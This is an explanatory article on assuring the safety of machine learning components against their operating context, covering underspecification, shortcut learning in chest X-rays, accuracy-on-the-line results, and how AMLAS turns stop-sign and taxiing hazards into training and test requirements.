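# Bringing the operating context into machine learning training for safety assurance

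## What is the operating context, and where does training lose sight of it?

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples rather than hand-written rules. Developers give an algorithm a large set of data, and the algorithm fits a mathematical function, the model, to it. Engineers build these models into larger systems as components. For example, one finds pedestrians in the video from a car's camera, and another marks suspicious areas on an X-ray image. Whether a component is safe depends on much besides the model, such as how fast the car is going and how well it brakes in the wet, or which scanner the hospital owns and whether a doctor checks the output. The *operating context* is the environment, users, equipment and surrounding system in which people use a trained model.

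Safety engineers start from the operating context. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) write in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that "safety is inherently context-sensitive". Training instead begins with a data set and an average error, so anything in the context that is not reflected in either is unlikely to influence the model.

### How developers train a model

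Most perception components come from supervised learning. Each training example is a pair: an input xᵢ, such as a photograph, and the correct output yᵢ, its label, which usually comes from a person. To a computer the photograph is a list of numbers, more than six million of them for a single frame of high-definition video. Developers assume that some unknown function f links inputs to labels, and training looks for a function h that comes close to it. A *loss function* measures the error, and training adjusts the model's internal parameters in small steps to shrink the average over all n examples:

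L(h) = (1/n) × [ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here ℓ is the loss on one example. Developers also choose *hyperparameters*, the training settings that the algorithm does not learn from the data, such as the step size, the length of training or the complexity of the model.

Developers divide their data because they want the model to work on inputs outside the training set. They use training data to fit the model's parameters and validation data to compare hyperparameter settings, often over many rounds. They keep verification data out of both steps for a later check, ideally by an independent team. (In software engineering, "validation" means an independent judgement of whether a system meets its users' needs.) A *held-out test* uses data that developers drew from the same source as the training data but kept out of training. A *stress test* uses inputs that testers chose to represent a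 particular condition, such as fog, or a change of conditions. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the training data and the inputs the model receives in use.

The survey that frames much of this subject, *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), divides the whole process into four stages:

1. In data management, a team collects and labels examples, cleans them, and often adds altered or artificial ones (augmentation).
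2. In model learning, the *training stage*, developers choose a type of model, a loss function and hyperparameters, and fit the model. They may start from a model that someone trained for a related task, which is transfer learning.
3. In model verification, testers run the model on the verification data, and sometimes prove mathematically that it has some property.
4. In deployment, engineers connect the model to the rest of the system, monitor it and update it.

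The stages form a loop, since a failure at verification sends the team back to the data or the training. The process starts with requirements. For example, a car company that wants to sell a self-driving car in Britain can derive a requirement for a model that classifies British road signs.

### Assurance, and the words for context

*Assurance* is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a component is safe enough for its intended use. *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2025), the international standard for the vocabulary, defines it more generally as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds or will hold. It defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about some property under stated conditions, so nobody can assure the claim "this model is safe" until someone states the conditions.

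Engineers set out the evidence in a *safety case*. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) adopts a common definition of this as a structured argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The nuclear, rail, aerospace and defence industries have used safety cases for years, and the makers of driverless cars may soon have to. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted a first international regulation for fully driverless systems and built it around a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation will still fail if more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months, according to the notification that the United Nations (2026)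 issued on 30 July.

The importance of context is easiest to see in medicine, from which Hawkins and colleagues draw several examples. The safety requirements for a cancer-screening model depend on the clinical pathway around it, particularly on how closely an independent clinician scrutinises its output. They also depend on the X-ray machine, because performance may vary between devices and even between configurations of one device. Models that predict deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care are highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which vary with demand and capacity. A hospital short of beds may admit only the sickest patients, so the model is applied to a different group even though the software hasn't changed. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson warn in their practical guidance, *Implementing requirements using ML*, that the same model can be fit for purpose in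 one system and unfit in another.

Two further terms describe parts of the context. The first is the *operational design domain* (ODD), the written statement of the conditions under which a system, or a learnt component in it, should work. The term comes from driving. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes its definition from the vehicle standard SAE J3016 and mentions restrictions on environment, geography, time of day, traffic and road. An ODD can be narrow. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, an automotive standards body, contrasts a slow shuttle on predefined urban routes, among pedestrians and cyclists, with a motorway system for dry conditions only. Guidance from the University of York requires the vehicle to detect when the ODD's conditions no longer hold and then to reach a safe state, for instance by handing control back to a human driver.

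An ODD can include rain without specifying how often it rains. The *operational profile* specifies how often engineers expect each kind of input or condition in use. For example, it can include the number of stop signs a car will pass in 1,000 miles, which directly affects safety. If the public will tolerate only so many missed signs per 1,000 miles, then on roads with ten times as many signs, the car's chance of missing each one must be one tenth as large. The same distinction applies to data. A data set is *complete* when it contains the relevant conditions and combinations of conditions, and *representative* when it contains them in the proportions stated for the operating context.

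### A stop-sign detector and the inputs it can meet

Paterson and colleagues demonstrate their method on a component that recognises traffic signs, focusing on stop signs. This detector is also the running example here. A camera on the car produces a stream of frames. In each frame, the detector draws boxes around objects and then labels each box, for example as "car" or a type of sign. A database of objects combines these results with information from other sensors, and a decision component uses the database to control the brakes, accelerator and steering.

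If the detector misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. If it mistakes an advertising board for a stop sign, the car may brake for nothing and be hit from behind. If it detects a real sign but puts it in the wrong place, a sign meant only for vehicles leaving a motorway at the next exit could stop the car on the main carriageway. Paterson and colleagues observe that the likelihood and impact of each failure depend on where the system operates and on the vehicle that carries it.

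To reason about what such a detector might meet, Ashmore and colleagues distinguish four sets of inputs.

| Set of inputs | What it contains | Example for a camera |
|---|---|---|
| Input domain (I) | Everything the model can accept | Any grid of pixels of the right size |
| Operational domain (O) | What engineers may expect in the intended use | A view of the road with a fly on the lens |
| Failure domain (F) | What may arrive when another part of the system fails | The same view through a cracked lens |
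| Adversarial domain (A) | What may arrive when someone attacks the system | An image with small changes that cause a wrong label |

The last three are subsets of the first, and they can overlap. The input domain is enormous. Ashmore and colleagues give the example of a small grey-scale image, 256 by 256 pixels with 256 possible shades for each pixel. The number of possible images of that size has more than 157,000 digits, and nearly all of these images look like static. Only a tiny fraction are images that a car might record on a road.

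A fly and a crack may spoil a camera image in similar ways. The survey separates them because the fly belongs to the environment and the crack to the state of the system, and engineers identify the two differently. They learn about flies, fog and low sun from people who know the roads. To find faults such as cracks, they examine each part of the system's architecture and ask which failures could reach the model's input. Some failures cannot, for example because the system withholds images from a camera that has failed its built-in test. In both cases, someone who knows the context has to decide which conditions to include, because the training data does not determine this.

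### What an ordinary loss leaves out

The requirement for the whole car is simply to identify every stop sign in time to stop comfortably. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection* uses nearly this sentence as an example of a safety requirement whose relation to detailed machine learning requirements is not obvious. A standard loss illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a frame contains a stop sign and the detector assigns the label "stop sign" a probability p. The usual loss for that label is −log p, so if p is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3.

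The same frame could occur in two situations, described here with illustrative figures. In both, the sign is 60 metres ahead. A car travelling at speed v with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. In the first situation, the car is travelling at 13 m/s on a dry road and can decelerate at 6 m/s², so it needs about 14 metres. This leaves ample time to correct the error using later frames. In the second, the car is travelling at 20 m/s on a slippery road and can decelerate at only 3 m/s². It needs about 67 metres, so it can't stop before the sign even if it brakes immediately. The loss is 2.3 in both situations because its formula includes neither speed nor braking distance.

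The loss also has no term for fog. Fog changes the pixels and so may lower p, but the loss does not distinguish a low p caused by fog from one caused by anything else. In fog the sign also comes into view late, which leaves fewer frames in which to recover from a miss. Each sign appears in many frames as the car passes, and the decision component can use all of them. An average over separate frames can be the same whether ten misses are scattered over ten signs, which may do no harm, or occur in a row on one sign, which may cause a collision. For position, Paterson and colleagues point out that object detectors are scored on how much two boxes overlap in the image, not on metres of road.

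Averaging also counts every example equally in L(h), so the proportions of the data set serve as the operational profile, whether or not anyone intended them to. If one frame in a thousand shows fog, foggy frames get a thousandth of the weight, even for a car that will spend its winters in a foggy valley.

Developers can account for the operating context by changing the loss, the data or how they choose between candidate models, but the ordinary workflow does little to prompt them to do so. In conventional safety-critical software, engineers break a requirement down level by level and can trace each piece. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2021), in the journal version of *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, note that the machine learning workflow has no formal counterpart to this process. They list loss functions that fail to capture the original intent among the errors that can result.

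### Five open problems

In their survey, Ashmore and colleagues list ten open problems for the training stage. They saw a common theme in many of them, "the need for integrating concerns associated with the operating context" into that stage, and linked five of the ten to it.

- *Choosing measures that represent the context (ML01).* Accuracy and similar scores are so easy to produce that researchers report them without explaining their relevance to the intended use. The complaint has outlasted the survey: Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, still has to argue, for aeronautics, that the safety assessment must influence which performance metrics developers select.
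- *Using the context to tune hyperparameters (ML03).* Teams take the default values of a software framework, follow the literature, or let a program search through many combinations. The survey found no clear consensus on how to tune. An automatic search usually ranks the candidates by a validation score, so the context has a say only if the score reflects it.
- *Separating the effects of different disturbances (ML05).* Rain, glare and a half-hidden sign can occur in the same frame. A single error figure for the whole test set conceals how much each contributes, and in an open environment such as a public road it is hard to pull them apart.
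- *Inferring contextual robustness from metrics (ML06).* *Contextual robustness* is the ability to keep working under changes that occur in the operating context, such as haze or sensor noise. Developers have general techniques that make models less fragile without any knowledge of the changes to come, but a good robustness score need not refer to anything a driver would recognise. For a self-driving car, the survey remarks, robustness to image contrast means less than robustness to the weather.
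- *Recognising similar contexts (ML07).* Transfer learning saves time when the old and new uses are similar enough, and it might even let engineers reuse safety evidence. There is no agreed way to measure "similar enough" for inputs as complex as images. A data set of German road signs is not relevant for British roads, in the survey's example, though a model trained on it could still be a useful starting point.

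The other five concern trade-offs between goals at run time, the effect of hyperparameters on performance, faults in reused models, and two questions about interpreting complex models.

Ashmore and colleagues also describe a gap in the feedback between stages. When verification shows that the detector fails in fog, the data team knows to collect or generate more foggy images. They found no comparable method for deciding how to change the type of model or the hyperparameters, so test findings about the operating context may inform the data but not these choices.

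The survey appeared in 2019, and the 2021 journal version kept the same five problems. The later sections cover what researchers have done about them since.

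## Why is a good score on held-out data not enough?

Suppose a stop-sign detector finds 99% of the 10,000 signs in a held-out test. This is a good estimate of its detection rate on new frames from the same source, with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. As Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy on the Line*, a good result on such a test guarantees performance only on further data drawn in the same way as the training set.

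The 99% is also an average. If one sign in a thousand stands in fog, the test contains about ten foggy signs. A detector that misses all ten and 90 others scores 99%, and so does one that finds every foggy sign but misses 100 in clear weather. The first detector is useless on a foggy road, but a developer who compares only the scores has no reason to prefer the second.

### Same training, different models

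Ordinary training produces models that score alike on the held-out test but behave differently on other data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) is the standard source on this. It calls a training process *underspecified* if it can return many models with about equally good held-out performance.

D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people infect others, and D, the number of days a person stays infectious. In the first weeks, nearly everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. We can estimate this difference from those weeks' data, but not β or D separately. For illustration, β = 0.4 with D = 5 gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does β = 0.25 with D = 20. Both pairs fit the early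 data equally well, but at the peak about 15% of the population is infected at once if D is 5, and about 48% if D is 20. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure started. Epidemiologists deal with this by using outside knowledge, for example from studies of how long patients carry the virus.

Training a modern neural network sets millions of parameters and involves arbitrary choices, such as the parameters' random starting values. A single number, the random *seed*, usually fixes these choices. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the seed. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already learnt from 300 million other images, varying the seed only in the final phase of training. They then stress-tested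 the copies on artificially degraded photographs and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation between copies) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation between copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
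| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

On pixelated images the ResNet-50 copies differed about 20 times as much as on ordinary ones, and the held-out score did not reliably predict which copies would do better. These differences are small next to the fall in accuracy that all the copies share, from 76% to about 20%, so the seed explains little of the failure on pixelated images. The experiment shows only that the training left part of the behaviour under these conditions to chance. Changing only the seed probably understates the problem, since developers also make many other choices for convenience.

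The medical results are closer to a safety case. The team trained ten models, again identical apart from their random starting values, to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect). The AUC varied more between the ten models on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The difference was unlikely to be noise (p = 0.007), although the new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test. Results for skin conditions were weaker. Only one skin type showed more variation than chance would easily explain, and D'Amour and colleagues call that analysis exploratory.

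They also trained 15 models to predict acute kidney injury from the records of American veterans' hospitals. On a scale of 0 to 100, the held-out scores all lay between 34.6 and 36.6. They then shifted the time of day in the records and deleted blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Both features largely reflect hospital routine, such as when ward rounds take place, so the predictions of a model that relied on physiology should have changed little. Instead, the scores fell and differed more between models. In two models that differed only in their random seed, the changes to the records mostly altered decisions about different patients. A hospital with different routines could therefore get quite different warnings from two models that its supplier considers equivalent.

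Later work has repeated the finding with newer systems. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports on six versions of a speech-recognition model that differed only in their random seed. Their word error rates varied by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings. Harder recordings from LibriSpeech also increased the spread, but much less, so most of the increase came from the change of source.

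The effect varies in size. In *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), language models trained with three different seeds mostly agreed on tests of grammar. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02. The few larger gaps tended to occur on constructions the models had learnt poorly. Three seeds is a small sample, but the result suggests that the spread depends on how strongly the training data determine the behaviour under test.

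For assurance, a stress-test result therefore applies only to the trained model that was tested. If a team retrains its stop-sign detector with the same data and settings, the new version may match the old held-out score and still behave differently in fog. Comparisons between methods also need more evidence. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that in medical imaging, because results vary between random seeds, one model must beat another by a larger margin before anyone can claim that it is better.

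### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Besides failing to distinguish between models, training can favor the wrong one. In *shortcut learning*, a model relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but may not do so elsewhere.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and a network in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled "pneumonia", compared with about 1% at each of the others. A model trained on images from NIH and Mount Sinai together reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two systems, but only 0.815 on the Indiana images. Its AUC was also lower when NIH and Mount Sinai were tested separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733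 for NIH.

AUC compares pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without. In the combined test, about nine in ten of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about eight in ten of the others came from NIH. A model can therefore rank most pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues checked this by ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, ignoring the X-rays, and got an AUC of 0.861.

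A network can easily recognise which hospital an image came from. One trained to do this was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. Some images showed a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. In a sample of NIH images, most regions of the picture were each enough to identify the hospital.

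To test whether pneumonia models rely on such signs, the team built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only the share of cases from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on held-out images from both | AUC on Indiana images |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
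| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The held-out score rose as the hospital became more predictive of the diagnosis. A developer choosing by that score would have picked the model that scored 0.899, which did worst in Indiana. The Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia images, so the differences within the last column are uncertain. The gap between the two columns is statistically clear for all four unbalanced sets and disappears for the balanced one. The hospitals also differed in how readily they labelled an image as pneumonia, and Zech and colleagues could not separate all the causes of the bias.

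Using data from only one hospital does not remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without a single error in 6,254 test images. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41% against 33%). *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports the same problem in COVID-19 models, which lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals.

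With underspecification, several models tie on the held-out test, so developers can add a further requirement without lowering the score. D'Amour and colleagues give a preliminary example, a kidney model that did just as well on the held-out test when trained without the time stamps. But where a shortcut raises the score, removing it lowers the score. The balanced pneumonia model scores much lower than its rivals, and a team that has promised its customer an AUC of 0.85 will find it hard to choose that model.

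### Accuracy on the line

Many measurements suggest that the held-out score is a better guide than these cases imply. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. On many data sets the points lay almost exactly on a line, a pattern known as *accuracy on the line*. R², which is 1 if the points lie exactly on the line, was 0.990 for small photographs with artificial fog, 0.984 for satellite images from later years, and 0.996 for a newly collected version of the ImageNet test. Changing the hyperparameters, the length of training or the amount of data moved models along the line but hardly ever off it.

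Accuracy still falls under the shift, though predictably. Miller and colleagues offer a simplified mathematical model in which

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data).

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The shift multiplies the distance between the classes by α and the noise by γ, so a model that is more accurate on familiar data is also more accurate on shifted data. If α/γ is 0.7, for example, 95% accuracy on familiar data falls to about 87% on shifted data, and 99% falls to about 95%.

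If this held everywhere, developers could train for the highest held-out score. The linear trend is compatible with the spread between seeds, however. The line is fitted to models whose accuracies differ widely, so a few points of scatter around it barely affect R². D'Amour and colleagues compared models with nearly the same held-out accuracy, and the line is little help in choosing between such models. Near the end of development, a team is usually making that kind of choice.

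The mathematical model also assumes that the shift moves the data in a random direction, unrelated to what the trained model relies on. This assumption fails when the trained model relies on a shortcut. For example, if an X-ray model has learnt to recognise the hospitals it was trained on, moving it to a new hospital removes the cues it depends on.

Miller and colleagues also report exceptions. The most serious is in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which models look for breast cancer. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored between about 50%, no better than guessing, and 95% at a new hospital. The variation remained after the team averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs. Even simple random noise can weaken the relation between accuracy on familiar and shifted data, with an R² of only 0.44 for one kind of noise in small photographs. *Accuracy on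 the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data together with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on shifted data.

A strong overall correlation between held-out and shifted accuracy can also hide failures within the shifted data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on a fifth. The correlation between accuracy on held-out data from the first four collections and accuracy on the fifth was +0.86. The team then used an optimisation algorithm to search the fifth collection for images on which the correlation was as negative as possible. On a subset of 55,000 images, about three quarters of the total, it was −0.60, so models with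 better held-out scores tended to be less accurate for these patients.

The search was designed to find such a subset, so the result needs checks, and Salaudeen and colleagues made several. They measured the correlation on models that were not used in the search. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that most models got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the subset is not just a collection of hard cases. The size of the subset that such a search can find depends on the data. In a benchmark of drawings and photographs, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation held only 6% of the images. Salaudeen and colleagues write in the published abstract that the line "can be" a product of averaging, and the evidence does not support a much stronger claim.

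The more awkward limit is that engineers can seldom describe these subsets in terms they could write into an ODD. Patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lung were more common in the X-ray subset, but most data sets lack the records needed to find such a pattern.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the line appears because popular test sets leave out the harmful changes in shortcuts that they should contain. Accuracy on the line therefore depends on the pair of data sets. It is a reasonable basis for discarding weak models early. To know whether it holds for a particular valley in winter, a team needs labelled images from that valley, and with those it can measure the detector's performance there directly.

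### Would thorough testing be enough?

A developer could accept all of this and still train models as usual, test them under every condition that matters, and reject any that fail. This is partly right, because no training method removes the need for thorough tests built around each application, which D'Amour and colleagues also call for.

But failing a test does not give the team a better model. The team could train many copies and keep the best. If the accuracies of the 50 ResNet-50 copies on pixelated images follow a bell curve around 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the best copy should reach about 25%, which is still far too low. BiT, with its larger network and far more varied training data, averaged 55.5%. Selection can only pick from the range of models that the training process produces. The copy that does best on pixelation is also not particularly likely to do best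 on blur or contrast, because D'Amour and colleagues found only weak correlations between stress tests.

Choosing a model by its test results also makes those results less reliable. Suppose a validation set contains just two images of some rare condition. A model that guesses between two answers gets both right one time in four. Among 20 such models, at least one will almost certainly get both right and appear to have mastered the condition. A similar problem arose in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), which compared methods for removing shortcuts from trained models. The validation score, an average over groups of images, consistently overestimated performance on the final test. On one set of celebrity portraits, it also led the researchers to choose the wrong layer of the network to correct. They chose the first layer, which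 gave the best validation score, but correcting the sixth gave the best final test score.

The same thing can happen in the loop between verification and training that Ashmore and colleagues describe. Each time a detector fails in fog and the team adjusts it and retests it on the same foggy frames, an eventual pass becomes weaker evidence that the detector works in fog. Testing on new frames would restore the strength of that evidence, but fog on the right roads is slow and expensive to record. Larger test sets and fewer rounds of selection reduce the problem but don't remove it.

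Testers can also check only the conditions that somebody has thought of. At Mount Sinai, one department stored its X-rays with inverted colours, and nobody would have written a test for that before noticing it.

Changing how a model is trained can achieve what selection cannot. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, used Waterbirds, a data set in which water birds usually appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. Models learn to use the background, so they fail on birds shown against the less usual one, while their average accuracy stays high. Kumar slightly altered the training images, noted which of the model's answers flipped, and gave those images more influence in a new round of training. Accuracy on the group where the model did worst rose from 57.3% to 80.8%. With labels that identified the groups, it reached 85.8%, so explicit knowledge of the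 relevant conditions still helped.

Sometimes the missing knowledge is a rule. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) used the records of 85,432 men with prostate cancer to predict survival ten years after treatment. Clinicians expect that, all else being equal, a more advanced cancer stage never improves a patient's chances. Even with this many records, two common types of model failed to learn the rule and violated it in different ways. The team surveyed clinicians about which factors should only raise or only lower the chance of survival, then built the answers into training as constraints. The constrained models satisfied these constraints and predicted as well as before. Agreement with clinicians does not prove that a model will work in another hospital, and clinicians can be wrong.

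## How is an operating context turned into requirements for training?

To judge a model against its operating context, such as a road or a runway, developers need requirements derived from that context, because a held-out score only compares the model with its data. AMLAS, the University of York's assurance method, sets out how to derive them. The first two of its six stages go from the hazards of the whole system to figures that a machine learning team can train and test against. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people implicitly want from a component and the explicit requirements its developers work to. For example, human drivers understand what it means to notice a sign in time, but someone has to define it when software takes over the task.

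### From missed signs to metres and frames

In the scoping stage, engineers describe the system, its environment and the component's role, and then decide what the component must achieve for the system to be safe. They state this requirement without referring to any machine learning technique or metric. The requirement depends on the rest of the system. For example, if a car also has a reliable map of stop signs, its stop sign detector can be allowed to miss more of them. The requirement can also be less strict if a person checks the detector's output, though Hawkins and colleagues warn that people tend to trust automation too much.

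For stop signs, Paterson and colleagues begin with the number of misses that would be acceptable in 1,000 miles, for example by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. The operational profile converts this into an acceptable chance of missing one sign. The engineers next consider the frame rate and how the decision component combines frames. The car's top speed and its worst-case braking determine how early detection must happen. The resulting requirements, with illustrative figures, are:

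- SR1: the detector finds any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- SR2: the probability of reporting a stop sign where none exists is below 1% in each frame.
- SR3: the detector places signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

All three contain assumptions about the operating context. On the slippery road in the earlier braking example, for instance, the car needs 67 of the 80 metres to stop from 20 m/s. That leaves 13 metres, or about two thirds of a second, to recognise the sign. Above about 22 m/s (49 mph), the car can't stop within 80 metres, so SR1 is adequate only if something else limits speed on such roads.

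A 95% detection rate can hide a dangerous pattern of errors. Suppose a test includes 20 stop signs, each visible in the same number of frames. A detector that finds 19 of them in every frame and never finds the twentieth scores exactly 95%. "Any stop sign" probably means that the limit applies to each sign separately, but a tester who pools the frames from all 20 signs would miss the failure.

SR2 is less strict than it looks, because at 30 frames a second a 1% error rate means 18 false stop signs a minute. This is tolerable only if the false detections are brief and the decision component ignores brief detections. But an advertising board that resembles a stop sign may fool the detector in many consecutive frames.

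### Three needs in one average

The second stage of AMLAS translates these requirements into measures of a trained model. Paterson and colleagues use *mean average precision* (mAP), the usual score for object detectors. It combines three things:

- Recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds.
- Precision is the share of its reported signs that are real.
- Intersection over union (IoU) measures position. It is the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. A prediction counts as correct only if its IoU exceeds a chosen threshold, often 0.5.

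The detector gives each box a confidence score. As testers accept boxes with lower confidence, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision is precision averaged over all levels of recall from 0 to 1, and mAP is the mean of average precision over the types of object. The machine learning requirement, MLR1, is an mAP of at least 0.90 for stop signs.

Paterson and colleagues justify the single figure by saying that it reflects missed signs, false signs and position together. It also suits an automatic search over hyperparameters, which requires one number to rank candidates. But a good result on one need can then compensate for a bad result on another.

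Two imaginary detectors are tested on 100 stop signs, one to a frame. Detector A finds 90 signs and reports no false ones. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9 and counts as zero beyond that, so its average precision is 0.90. Detector B finds all 100 signs, but one in ten of its boxes is false at every confidence level, so its average precision is also 0.90. Both meet MLR1, but A violates SR1 because it misses 10% of the signs.

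Whether B satisfies SR2 depends on the number of frames, which average precision leaves out. B reports about 11 false signs, which is an acceptable rate of 0.6% over 2,000 frames but 5.5% over 200.

Position suffers most in the translation, since IoU measures overlap in the image and SR3 is in metres. Suppose the car estimates distance from the size of the box, and a sign 0.75 metres wide stands 40 metres ahead. An IoU threshold of 0.5 accepts a box with half the correct area, which would place the sign about 57 metres away, an error of 17 metres. Sideways, the same threshold rejects any box that is more than 0.25 metres off, although SR3 would accept 1.2 metres. One threshold is thus far too lax in one direction and needlessly strict in the other. (A car that measures distance with another sensor would avoid the first error.)

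Paterson and colleagues recognise that the 0.90 needs a justification. They propose calculating distances from the development images and showing that an overlap poor enough to violate MLR1 also violates SR3. Safety instead requires that any detector that violates SR3 also fails MLR1. An average over many images can hardly guarantee this, because a few large errors barely change the average.

The 2021 guidance warned against relying on a single measure, because a system can then pass its acceptance test and still behave in unintended ways. In their pedestrian detector example, Hawkins and colleagues set separate requirements: the detector must locate a person to within 5 pixels and recognise whether anyone is present with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Paterson and colleagues also return to separate figures later in the process, when they choose between trained candidates by comparing missed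 signs with false detections. A team could use separate figures from the start, with mAP to rank candidates and SR1 to SR3 as conditions that every candidate must meet. The 2025 paper still lists how to define precise metrics for safety requirements as an open question.

### Ranges of rain, fog and light

AMLAS also calls for a robustness requirement. For the stop-sign detector, this is MLR2, which requires the mAP of 0.90 to hold over the following ranges. Paterson and colleagues chose the features because they can compromise detection, and they expect domain experts to help set the limits.

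| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | none, 0°, 30°, 60° |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Obscured | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage | none, minor, severe |

The operating context enters most directly here, but the wording is ambiguous. The 0.90 could apply to the average over all 1,728 combinations of values, to each value in turn, or to each combination. With an average, good results on dry days can offset poor ones in fog. A requirement for every combination would prevent this, but the team would need test images of, for example, a damaged and half-hidden sign in fog at night. The next section examines whether the data contain such combinations.

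Using the same 0.90 throughout is also a simplification, because a detection rate that is high enough on dry roads may be too low on wet ones, where braking takes longer.

### From a failure target to a single image

Paterson and colleagues give no formula that links their accident-related targets to a score. Pai gives one for an aircraft braking system that watches for No Entry signs during taxiing and warns the crew. The pilot remains the main safeguard, so engineers rate a failure of the system as minor, which in aviation permits one failure in 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree, a diagram of how failures of parts combine into failures of the whole, allots 4 failures in 10,000 flights to missed signs. An aircraft meets two such signs per flight on average, so dividing the 4 failures by two gives a target of 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. The operational profile already affects the target at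 this stage, since twice as many signs per flight would halve it.

The detector examines 12 images on each approach to a sign. This number depends on the taxiing speed (up to 15.4 m/s), the pilot's reaction time (3 seconds), the braking rate (6 m/s²) and the greatest distance at which it must detect a sign (85 metres). At top speed, reacting and braking take about 66 metres, which leaves the system little more than a second to collect its images. The system confirms a sign if at least 6 of the 12 images contain a detection, in any order, so it fails if it misses the sign in 7 or more.

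Suppose the detector misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the other images. The number of misses then follows a binomial distribution:

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12.

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are misses. The failure probability just meets the target of 0.0002 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 0.00005, a quarter of the permitted rate. The training team's goal is therefore to find the sign in at least 90% of images.

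The goal depends on how many detections the confirmation rule requires. Pai's calculation would permit a miss rate of up to about 0.18 if five were enough, but only about 0.09 if seven were necessary. A looser rule also makes false alarms more likely. Pai leaves false alarms to future work and accepts that the present requirements are too optimistic without them.

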